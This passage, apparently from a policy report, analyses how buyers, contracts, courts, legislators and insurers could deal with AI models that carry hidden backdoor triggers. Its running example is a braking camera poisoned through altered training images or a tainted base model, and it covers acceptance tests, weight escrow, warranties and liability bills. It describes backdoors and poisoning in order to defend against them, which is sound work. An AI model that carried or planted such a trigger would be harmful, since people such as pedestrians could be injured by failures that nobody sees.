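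A buyer may have nobody to negotiate with if the model is free. The Business Software Alliance expects open-source developers to refuse special government terms in all circumstances. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, likewise said that one proposed clause would pass unworkable duties on to developers of open-weight models.

A buyer of a free, open model at least has the weights and can run any test it likes. A customer of a closed model deals with a company that could sign a warranty, but usually gets no weights to test. Small buyers of the same open model can share the cost of having a laboratory test it. They can also buy from an intermediary, such as the camera supplier, that is willing to warrant the model.

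### What public buyers require

Governments buy enough to set terms. For US civilian agencies, the main guidance is *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the director of the White House budget office. Vought tells agencies that evaluate AI independently to use their own test data, which the vendor should not have access to and which should resemble what the system will meet in use. Keeping the data secret stops a vendor from tuning its model to the test, but data that resembles ordinary use will hardly ever contain a rare trigger. The memo has applied to new solicitations since the end of September 2025. It excludes national security systems and common commercial products that contain AI, so an agency buying ordinary cars with automatic brakes probably doesn't have to follow it.

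The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has drafted a contract clause for large language models that process government data. Its *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) invited comments on a revised draft until 3 August. Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding Requirements for Government Contractors* (2026) notes that GSA may adopt the clause through formal rulemaking, a deviation from its existing regulation, or both.

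Congress has been more direct about the military. The annual defence act became law on 18 December 2025. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Department of Defense 180 days to write a security policy for its AI, including standards for testing and auditing. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the department to develop a security framework and change its contract rules so that suppliers follow it. The framework covers model weights and training data, and it must address risks from insiders. But Congress set no deadline for the new contract rules, and it told the department to weigh their benefits against how much they would slow AI development.

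Those rules may not cover the companies where tampering begins. The Business Software Alliance points to another section of the act, which limits the clauses that the Pentagon can impose on subcontractors selling commercial products. Once the Pentagon publishes a list of permitted clauses, it can require only those. A company that sells a general vision model to a defence contractor could therefore avoid a backdoor-testing clause if it is not on the list.

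The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) gives public buyers an optional schedule to attach to a contract. The Commission calls it a working document that does not reflect its official position. The supplier must test the system before delivery against thresholds set in advance, but the buyer has to fill in most of the security measures in an annex. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity "an empty shell". That criticism is fair, but a buyer who knows what to ask for could write a backdoor test into the annex.

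| Rule | Status | Wording closest to backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Vought's memo | Binds most civilian agencies | None, only general testing of performance and risk |
| U.S. Congress, section 1512 | Binds the Department of Defense | Model tampering and supply-chain attacks |
| U.S. Congress, section 1513 | Binds the department, which must write the contract rules | Data poisoning and adversarial tampering |
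| General Services Administration's clause | Draft | Covert changes to a model, in a question to commenters |
| European Commission's clauses | Voluntary | Data poisoning and model poisoning, "where appropriate" |

None of these rules prescribes weight analysis or trigger inversion. A buyer who wants either has to write the clause.

### What the supplier hands over before delivery

The contract should first require a provenance record. The Commission's clauses already ask for much of this information, including how the supplier used or modified other companies' pre-trained systems. A supplier may say it does not know a model's whole history. The Business Software Alliance describes a "hidden lineage", in which a model's documents omit its ancestry after fine-tuning or distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one). The supplier can still record what it did itself and mark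 the rest as unknown. If the record has large gaps, the buyer can test the model more thoroughly or pay less for it.

Access to the weights matters even more. Reese and colleagues explain that the TrojAI programme concentrated on finished models because organisations that acquire models can often see little or none of the training data. For a language model, the buyer should also ask for the tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens. AI News (2026) reports that Microsoft's scanner needs both the weights and the tokeniser.

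Suppliers will resist disclosing model weights by calling them a trade secret, and the GSA has accepted that argument. Under its revised draft, contractors need not disclose the weights, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The government would give up the access that the best detectors require. A better compromise would be escrow, in which a neutral company holds a copy of the weights and releases it only to an agreed laboratory, for the acceptance test or after an accident.

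The contract needs to set a numerical requirement for the backdoor test, because a supplier will prefer to promise "reasonable testing in line with industry practice", which it could satisfy with accuracy tests alone.

### An acceptance condition for the braking camera

In plain words, the car maker's condition could read:

1. Eight weeks before delivery, the supplier gives the agreed laboratory the exact model file that the camera will run, the published model it came from and the records of every change.
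2. The laboratory scans the file by weight analysis and trigger inversion. In an earlier trial on similar camera models, its methods must together have found at least 60 of 100 planted sticker triggers and wrongly flagged no more than 5 of 100 clean models.
3. If the scan raises no alarm, the camera passes.
4. If it raises an alarm, the laboratory has four weeks to find a pattern that makes the camera fail. It tests the pattern in 20 runs towards a dummy in clear daylight. If the camera misses the dummy at least twice, the buyer may reject it, whether or not anyone planted the pattern.
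5. If the laboratory finds no such pattern, the supplier must retrain from a different published model or pay for a sensor that can brake without the camera.
6. A pass does not reduce the buyer's rights if a trigger comes to light later.

The limit of two misses allows for chance errors. A sound camera that misses the dummy in 1 per cent of runs would fail the test less than 2 per cent of the time. A camera with a backdoor would still fail about 93 per cent of the time, even if the trigger pattern worked in only one run in five.

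The supplier will object that anyone who searches hard enough can find a pattern that fools a clean camera. Item 2 limits this problem because the search begins only after an alarm, and the laboratory's methods must have cleared at least 95 of 100 clean models. Item 5 is more expensive for the supplier. If retraining costs €1 million and 5 per cent of clean models raise an alarm that nobody can explain, the average cost is €50,000 per clean model, which the supplier will probably add to its price.

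If no laboratory can meet item 2, the car maker would do better to spend the money on a radar sensor.

### What the supplier must do after delivery

A passing test result applies only to the file tested, so the supplier must give notice when that file changes. Vought encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor return to the old version if it does not. He also suggests requiring notice of new AI features. But an update can introduce a backdoor without adding a feature, so the contract should require notice whenever the file's digital fingerprint changes. Suppliers that update every week will offer notice of "material" changes only. A buyer could accept brief notice for small fixes and insist on a new scan only when the weights or the network's structure change.

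A duty to report suspected tampering warns the buyer before anyone has proved an attack. Finding a trigger in a supplier's own scan does not alone start the Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour deadline. PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* (2026) describes a 72-hour deadline in the GSA draft for incidents that affect companies handling government data, followed by daily updates. A supplier will reasonably want to report only confirmed tampering, since most alarms are false. The contract could give the supplier ten days to investigate an alarm, make any report confidential, and state that a report is not an admission of fault.

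The supplier also has to preserve evidence. Under the GSA draft, contractors would keep logs and forensic material for at least 90 days after an incident. The Commission's clauses require the supplier to keep the logs it controls until the contract ends and then hand them over. Neither period is long enough for the pedestrian, who has three years to sue and may be hurt years after the sale. Old models take little space to store. If a 500-megabyte model changes every month for ten years, all 120 versions fit into 60 gigabytes. Street images take up far more space and raise privacy problems, so a supplier can reasonably ask to keep only those from collisions and unexplained failures. The buyer has good reason to insist on storage in the contract, because the supplier may not want to keep evidence that a victim could use against it.

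An audit lets the buyer check whether the provenance record is true. Under the European Commission's clauses, a public buyer can audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification, and may use an independent auditor. The buyer pays for the audit, but owes the supplier no fee for its work if the audit reveals a breach. The GSA draft would let the government run automated assessments at any time and suspend a model until the contractor fixes its performance.

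Suppliers usually ask for advance notice of audits and try to exclude their subcontractors. Excluding subcontractors would be a serious limit here, because the person who altered the street images may work for the data vendor, which has no contract with the car maker. The camera supplier would have to put the same audit right into its own contract with the vendor.

### Who pays if the test missed something

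A warranty is a promise about the product. If the supplier warrants that the camera has no hidden trigger and one is found, the car maker can claim for breach of contract, normally without having to show that the supplier was careless. The warranty should describe the failure without specifying its cause, because otherwise the supplier could argue that it doesn't cover a natural trojan, a trigger that nobody planted.

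A warranty that a component has no backdoor "to the best of the supplier's knowledge" gives the buyer little protection, because the supplier seldom knows about a backdoor when there is one. Suppliers will offer this wording on the grounds that they cannot promise what no test can establish. They can still fairly give an unqualified promise about their own conduct, such as which files they used and which tests they ran. The parties can then negotiate a price for the remaining risk, since a warranty can make a supplier pay for a defect it could not have found.

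An indemnity is a promise to reimburse the buyer for particular losses. The car maker can already recover part of a victim's compensation from other liable companies under the product liability directive, but an indemnity can also cover legal fees and the cost of a recall. The Commission's model clause covers only claims over intellectual property, data protection and similar rights, so a public buyer who wants cover for injuries has to add it.

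Suppliers limit indemnities mainly with a cap. Suppose the car maker pays €5 million a year for its cameras, and the supplier caps its liability at twice that, or €10 million. If replacing the cameras' AI model costs €30 per car for a million cars, the car maker pays €20 million of the €30 million bill. A higher cap helps only if the supplier has the money, so the buyer should also ask for proof of insurance that does not exclude deliberate tampering. These limits do not affect the pedestrian's own claim.

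### Banning a country or testing the component

Public buyers can also refuse AI from certain countries. Under Vought's memo, it is US policy to buy American AI where the law allows. The General Services Administration first proposed that contractors use only American systems, defined in its *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as those "developed and produced in the United States". After industry objected, the agency instead proposed requiring contractors to use American language models as much as possible. Crowell reports that incidental foreign components, such as open-source software, would be acceptable if they bring no security or foreign-control risk. PolicyRisk notes that the revised draft still bans components from companies directed or controlled by adversary governments. The defence act also widens purchasing bans tied to foreign adversaries, according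 to King & Spalding's *FY 2026 NDAA* (2026).

The case for a ban is strongest when a government can secretly order a company to alter its model. The order could come after the purchase, so a clean test at delivery wouldn't protect the buyer. Crowell notes that the GSA asked commenters about this risk of covert changes affecting a model's outputs while the contractor stays the same. A ban is also easy to apply to a product whose origin is obvious, and it doesn't depend on a good detector.

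Its main weakness is that an attacker can poison a model made anywhere, through the open web or through an insider at a trusted domestic company. A model's origin can also be hard to establish. If an American supplier fine-tunes a Chinese model and sells it under a new name, the buyer may see only the American company. The Business Software Alliance argues that the government should therefore allow foreign open models that meet existing security rules. But those rules largely concern the systems that hold government data, and a poisoned model can run on a secure server.

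Whether origin or testing matters more depends on how good the test is. Assume, purely for illustration, that 1 in 100 models from a rival state has a backdoor, compared with 1 in 1,000 from elsewhere, and that the test wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean models. The chance that a model has a backdoor is then:

| Origin | Not tested | Passed a test that finds 60 per cent | Passed a test that finds 95 per cent |
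|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 240 | About 1 in 1,900 |
| Elsewhere | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 2,400 | About 1 in 19,000 |

A rival state's model that passes the weaker test is still about four times as risky as an untested model from elsewhere, but one that passes the stronger test is safer than the untested model. The risks are equal when the test finds about 91 per cent of backdoors. No published result shows that detection rate for braking cameras. On these assumptions, a buyer of safety components has good reason to consider origin for now, but a domestic label is no reason to skip the test. If the true difference between countries is smaller than tenfold, a test with a lower detection rate would be enough to offset it.

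### When government specifications protect the supplier

A government that writes detailed requirements may end up protecting its supplier from injured people. The U.S. Supreme Court created this government-contractor defence in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards. The government's contract required a hatch that opened outwards. The court held that state law cannot make a supplier liable for a design defect in military equipment if:

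1. the United States approved reasonably precise specifications
2. the equipment conformed to them
3. the supplier warned the United States about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

Suppose the US Army buys trucks with the braking camera, and a truck hits a soldier beside a van with the sticker. The supplier would probably fail the first condition if the army had asked only for a camera that detects people. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), a supplier generally has no protection if it sold a stock model or if the specifications did not address the defect. If an attacker altered the training images, the supplier might fail the second condition too, because the camera would not match the design the army approved.

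The supplier would have a better defence if the army had ordered it to use a particular published model that was already poisoned. The third condition would then matter, but it covers only dangers that the supplier knew about. A supplier that never scanned the model has nothing to disclose, so it could benefit from not looking. A contract removes that advantage if it requires a scan and obliges the supplier to report every alarm.

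A supplier might also argue that it passed the army's own backdoor test and that the army accepted the remaining risk. *Hencely* makes that argument harder to win. A soldier injured by a suicide bomber at an American base in Afghanistan had sued the contractor responsible for supervising the bomber, who worked there. The court allowed the claim to proceed by six votes to three, saying that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed the very thing that the victim complains about. Ordering a scan does not direct the supplier to include a hidden trigger, and the order would not stop the supplier from running a better scan as well. But *Hencely* was about services, so the court's remarks on equipment are guidance rather than part of what it had to decide.

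Suppose the army had forbidden radar because its signals would reveal the truck to an enemy. The soldier's claim that the truck should have had radar would then probably fail, as the claim about the helicopter hatch did, but the claim that the camera contained a hidden trigger could still go ahead.

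## Proposals to change who bears the loss

Judges created the government-contractor defence, but legislators can change the liability rules for every victim, and several in Europe and the United States are trying to. Some want to make AI companies easier to sue, while others would rely on safety rules or protect companies whose products have passed an approved test. They disagree partly about whether the threat of a lawsuit makes companies careful, and hidden triggers are a hard case for the view that it does.

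### When a lawsuit is a weak threat

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works better when companies know more than regulators about the risks of their products, and that it is cheaper to run because courts act only after harm has occurred. He argued that regulation works better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause or would probably escape a lawsuit. He concluded that it often makes sense to use both.

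A silent failure makes escape more likely, because victims may never learn that there was anything to sue over. Take again the scan that costs €40,000 and finds 60 per cent of backdoors, and a camera model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a backdoor that would cause €200 million of harm. The scan prevents €120,000 of expected harm, but the supplier saves only the compensation that it would otherwise have paid:

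*S* = *p* × *d* × *q* × min(*L*, *A*)

Here *p* is the chance of a backdoor, *d* the share of backdoors the scan finds, *q* the chance that anyone discovers the trigger after it has hurt people, *L* the harm, and *A* the most the supplier can pay.

| Situation | What the scan saves the supplier | Worth €40,000 to the supplier? |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery is certain and the supplier can pay in full | €120,000 | Yes |
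| The chance of discovery is 1 in 4 | €30,000 | No |
| Discovery is certain, but the supplier has only €20 million | €12,000 | No |
| The chance is 1 in 4 and the supplier has only €20 million | €3,000 | No |

Even a rich supplier will skip the scan if the chance of someone discovering the trigger is below one in three. In theory, courts could correct this by multiplying damages. If the chance of discovery were one in four, they would award four times the harm, or €800 million, which few suppliers could pay. The car maker is better placed to put pressure on a small supplier, because it is liable for the same camera, has more money and can demand the scan in its purchase contract. But the car maker also gains less from the scan when nobody is likely to find the trigger.

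An authority can enforce a safety rule before any accident happens. If it inspected one supplier in ten and fined those that hadn't scanned for backdoors €1 million, a supplier that skipped the scan would face an expected fine of €100,000, and nobody would have to trace an injury to a backdoor. But the authority would have to decide whether the scan is worth requiring without knowing how common backdoors are.

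Sharkey gives a reason to keep liability while regulators are still learning. Lawsuits over medicines have uncovered hazards that the FDA had missed and could then act on. Similarly, regulators could learn what to test for if a court let an expert examine a camera's weights, but someone would first have to suspect enough to sue.

### Europe's dispute over a new liability law

The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. On 22 October 2026, the parties that support the Commission's president split over the proposal in the European Parliament. The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the law back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone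 charger innovative and that its manufacturer has to pay.

For the braking camera, that is already the law, since the car maker is strictly liable under the new product liability directive. The withdrawn proposal dealt with a different kind of claim, in which the victim has to show that someone was at fault. It would have made such claims easier in two ways:

1. A court could order the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence, even before a lawsuit, if the victim had a plausible claim and the company had refused to help.
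2. Once the victim had shown a relevant breach of duty, and that the AI system's output had caused the damage, the court could presume that the breach had led to the output. The company could rebut this.

The second rule would have helped with a hidden trigger, because a victim can seldom show how a supplier's carelessness about its data caused one wrong answer. The breaches that counted included failing to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, so a company that took no measures against poisoning would have risked having the presumption applied against it. A patient whose scan reader overlooked a tumour could have used the presumption more easily than the pedestrian, because the AI Act leaves cars mainly to vehicle legislation.

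Reviving the proposal would therefore change little for the pedestrian's claim against the car maker. It could matter more to people whose losses the product liability directive does not cover, such as the owner of a damaged delivery van, or someone with a purely financial loss in a country whose law compensates it. It might also help victims sue a careless publisher of a free model. Such a publisher currently risks little and would have somewhat more reason to test, but a victim who never suspects a trigger would still not sue.

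Van Sparrentak also wants a liability law to cover testing and development. If the car that hit the pedestrian was a prototype on a public road, the maker could argue that it had neither placed the car on the market nor put it into service, which is a defence under the product liability directive. The pedestrian would then depend on national traffic or negligence law, a gap that a new law could close.

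Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, also considers the Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous AI agents. One argument for their position is that the new product liability directive is only now taking effect, so nobody yet knows how well it works. Another is Shavell's point that regulation can reach companies that victims would never sue.

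Under this approach, the same companies would pay for the same losses as now, and pressure to test would come mostly from the AI Act. The Act is a weak basis for backdoor testing in the near term because its high-risk duties do not apply yet and do not specify a test. The centre-right is not united. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir that Axel Voss, a German member of the same political group as Kokalari, was among those pointing to gaps in the law. Parliament can ask for a new proposal, but only the Commission can make one.

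### A federal product liability law in the United States

The main American proposal is the *AI LEAD Act*, a Senate bill that Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would let victims sue in federal court, and it would settle the dispute over whether software counts as a product by defining AI systems as products.

Under the bill, a developer is strictly liable if its system was in "a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when sold or distributed. The pedestrian would have to propose a better design only if he claimed the developer designed the system carelessly. He could therefore avoid arguing over whether the trigger is a manufacturing defect or a design defect, unless judges use those old categories to interpret the phrase, which the bill does not define.

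More companies could have to pay, because the proposal defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system for their own use or someone else's. It has no exception for free models, so the publisher of the camera's base model could be strictly liable, unlike a non-commercial publisher in Europe. The publisher would not be strictly liable if someone else's substantial modification was the sole cause of the harm, but this defense would fail if the trigger was in the base model from the start.

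If a developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the bill would let the victim seek compensation from the deployer, meaning whoever uses the system or operates it for others. This would help when a small foreign company made the model. But the definition includes personal use, so on a literal reading, a car owner could be liable in place of a bankrupt camera supplier. The bill provides only that a deployer "may" be liable, so the court would have discretion. Congress should still explicitly exclude ordinary consumers, since they can neither test a model nor spread the loss.

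The bill also covers more kinds of loss, including financial and reputational injury and damage to any property except the AI system itself. The car's dented bonnet might qualify because it is not part of the AI system, which is the defective product. Owners of cars with a dormant trigger could claim for a fall in resale value, but they would need evidence of a concrete loss and would have to link it to the system's use.

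These wider losses make testing more valuable. If owners' claims added €100 million to the €200 million of harm in the earlier example, the scan would save a solvent supplier €45,000 at a 1 in 4 chance of discovery, just enough to cover its cost. The time limit also makes testing more valuable, because a trigger that came to light long after an accident could still lead to a claim. Victims would have four years from when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. The bill would make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limited a developer's liability, which could include the low caps that suppliers like to offer.

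Durbin argues that opening the courts will force companies to design for safety (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, Senator Hawley's office). One supporter quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee points out that product liability has long covered everything from car brakes to aspirin. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. The National Law Review's narrower objection is that the bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even over earlier harm, and a company cannot go back and test a camera it sold years ago.

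The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, according to BillTrack50, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it as "Introduced" in August 2026. It will lapse on 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

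Two newer proposals concern AI agents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill by Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable when agents hack someone. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Both proposals could matter if a hidden trigger made a coding agent attack another company, but they are not aimed at failures such as a camera missing a pedestrian.

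Senators have also discussed a regulatory alternative. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a plan under which the commerce secretary could ask AI developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The secretary could ask before anyone was harmed, which suits failures that go unnoticed. But the talks were about catastrophic risks from the largest developers, so the plan would probably not cover a camera supplier.

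### Protection for companies that pass a test

Another group of proposals would reward companies for testing by making them harder to sue. Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea in several states, wants AI companies to volunteer for certification by an independent body. In return, the companies would get protection from some kinds of liability, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025).

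The clearest current proposal is the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, introduced by Representative Mathews. The state's attorney general would license private verification organisations to check AI systems for named risks. If a verified system injured someone through one of those risks, the court would presume that the defendant was not liable. The victim could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the defendant had, for example, acted recklessly, misled the verifier or concealed a known weakness, and that this conduct had caused the injury.

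This would usually defeat the pedestrian's claim. A supplier that never knew about the trigger has concealed nothing, so the pedestrian would bear the loss. His best argument would be that the verifier had checked how well the camera detects pedestrians but not whether it contained hidden triggers, which are a separate risk. He would also have a case if the supplier knew that its scan missed 40 per cent of backdoors and did not tell the verifier.

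The bargain does make testing more attractive. With a 1 in 4 chance of discovery, a solvent supplier that skips the scan expects to pay €50,000 in compensation. Under ordinary liability, a €40,000 scan would reduce that amount by only €30,000, so the supplier would not buy it. If passing the scan removed all liability, the supplier would save the full €50,000 and buy the scan.

Victims as a group could gain. Without the scan, the expected harm is €200,000, of which the supplier pays €50,000 and victims bear €150,000. With the scan and full protection for the supplier, victims bear all the remaining harm, which is only €80,000. But if the scan caught less than a quarter of backdoors, victims would be worse off than before, while the supplier would keep the same protection. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains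 "notoriously difficult" to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what they should.

A supplier protected from liability would also have no reason to do more than the test requires, because adding a radar sensor or a second scan would save it nothing on compensation. Requiring the test and keeping liability would be better for victims. In the same example, they would bear €60,000, because the supplier would still pay for a quarter of the harm that the scan missed.

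Ohio's bill would put some pressure on the verifier. The attorney general would have to revoke the verifier's licence if a system it had verified caused the kind of harm that verification was supposed to prevent, unless the public interest required a chance to correct the problem. According to BillTrack50, the bill went to an Ohio House committee in February 2026.

California started with a similar idea and gave it up. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the drafts of Senator Jerry McNerney's bill. At first, certification was a complete defence, but a later draft made it only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. In the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, so a jury can hear about it and still find against the company.

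That wording is fairer to the pedestrian, but it gives companies less reason to volunteer. TechNet, an industry group, had complained about a lack of "clear incentives" in the January draft, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). Consumer lawyers also opposed that draft. Another weakness is that the law defines an audit as covering a company's internal controls and processes, so a supplier could pass without anyone scanning its model. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has another year to set criteria for the auditors.

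Other bills would protect developers in return for much less. Senator Cynthia Lummis's *RISE Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would require a developer to publish a model card, a document describing its AI product. The developer would then be immune from claims over errors when a licensed professional uses the product for a client. Her office argues that developers now face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly. But a doctor cannot learn about a hidden trigger from a model card whose author does not know about it. If a hidden trigger made an AI scan reader miss a tumour, the patient would bear the loss, or the doctor would if a court found the doctor careless, and the developer would gain nothing by testing for backdoors. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*.

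In Illinois, Senator Bill Cunningham's SB 3444 would shield developers of the most advanced models from claims over critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill, which OpenAI supports, was unlikely to pass because it required so little of companies. It calls for a public safety plan, among other things, but a company can publish one without looking for hidden triggers.

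### What insurance can and cannot do

Insurance can spread a loss that would bankrupt one company. A 1 in 1,000 chance of €200 million in claims is an expected loss of €200,000, or 20 cents for each of a million cars, before the insurer's costs and profit. Compulsory cover would also address Shavell's problem of the company that cannot pay. A supplier with €20 million would have to buy cover for the full €200 million, so its premium would reflect the whole risk.

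An insurer can reward testing with a lower premium. If every victim could prove a claim, the scan would cut expected claims from €200,000 to €80,000, and the insurer could offer a discount well above the scan's €40,000 cost. Insurers have combined cover with inspection since the nineteenth century, when the Hartford Steam Boiler company began inspecting the boilers it insured. But hidden triggers are harder to notice than boiler explosions. If victims discover only a quarter of triggers, the scan saves the insurer just €30,000, too little to fund a discount that covers the scan's cost.

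Backdoors are also hard to insure because the losses can occur together. If an insurer covers 40 camera suppliers that all built on the same poisoned model, it could face 40 large claims at once. It would therefore need to know each product's base model, and a provenance record would help it set the premium. New liability laws add to the uncertainty. The law firm Wiley's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk* includes a Michigan bill that would allow punitive damages for some harm to children from chatbots.

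The pedestrian may not notice any of this if the car's motor insurer pays him first. Exclusions matter more when that insurer tries to recover the money from the car maker or the camera supplier, whose own policies may not respond:

- **AI.** Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A camera that only detects pedestrians should fall outside them, because it generates no content. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for almost any use of AI, intended for policies such as directors' and professional liability.
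- **Cyberattacks.** Many general liability policies exclude some losses connected with data or cyberattacks, while cyber policies commonly exclude bodily injury. A supplier with both could find that neither covers a pedestrian hurt by a poisoned model.
- **State-backed attacks.** Since March 2023 the Lloyd's market in London has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or its security. One injured pedestrian would not meet that threshold, but a trigger that disabled the brakes of a million cars on the same day might.

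An insurer usually has to prove that an exclusion applies, which is difficult when nobody knows who planted the trigger. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, which Western governments blamed on Russia, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Its insurers cited a war exclusion, but a New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024. Insurers have since rewritten such clauses to mention cyberattacks, so suppliers would benefit from checking how their policies treat attacks that nobody can attribute.
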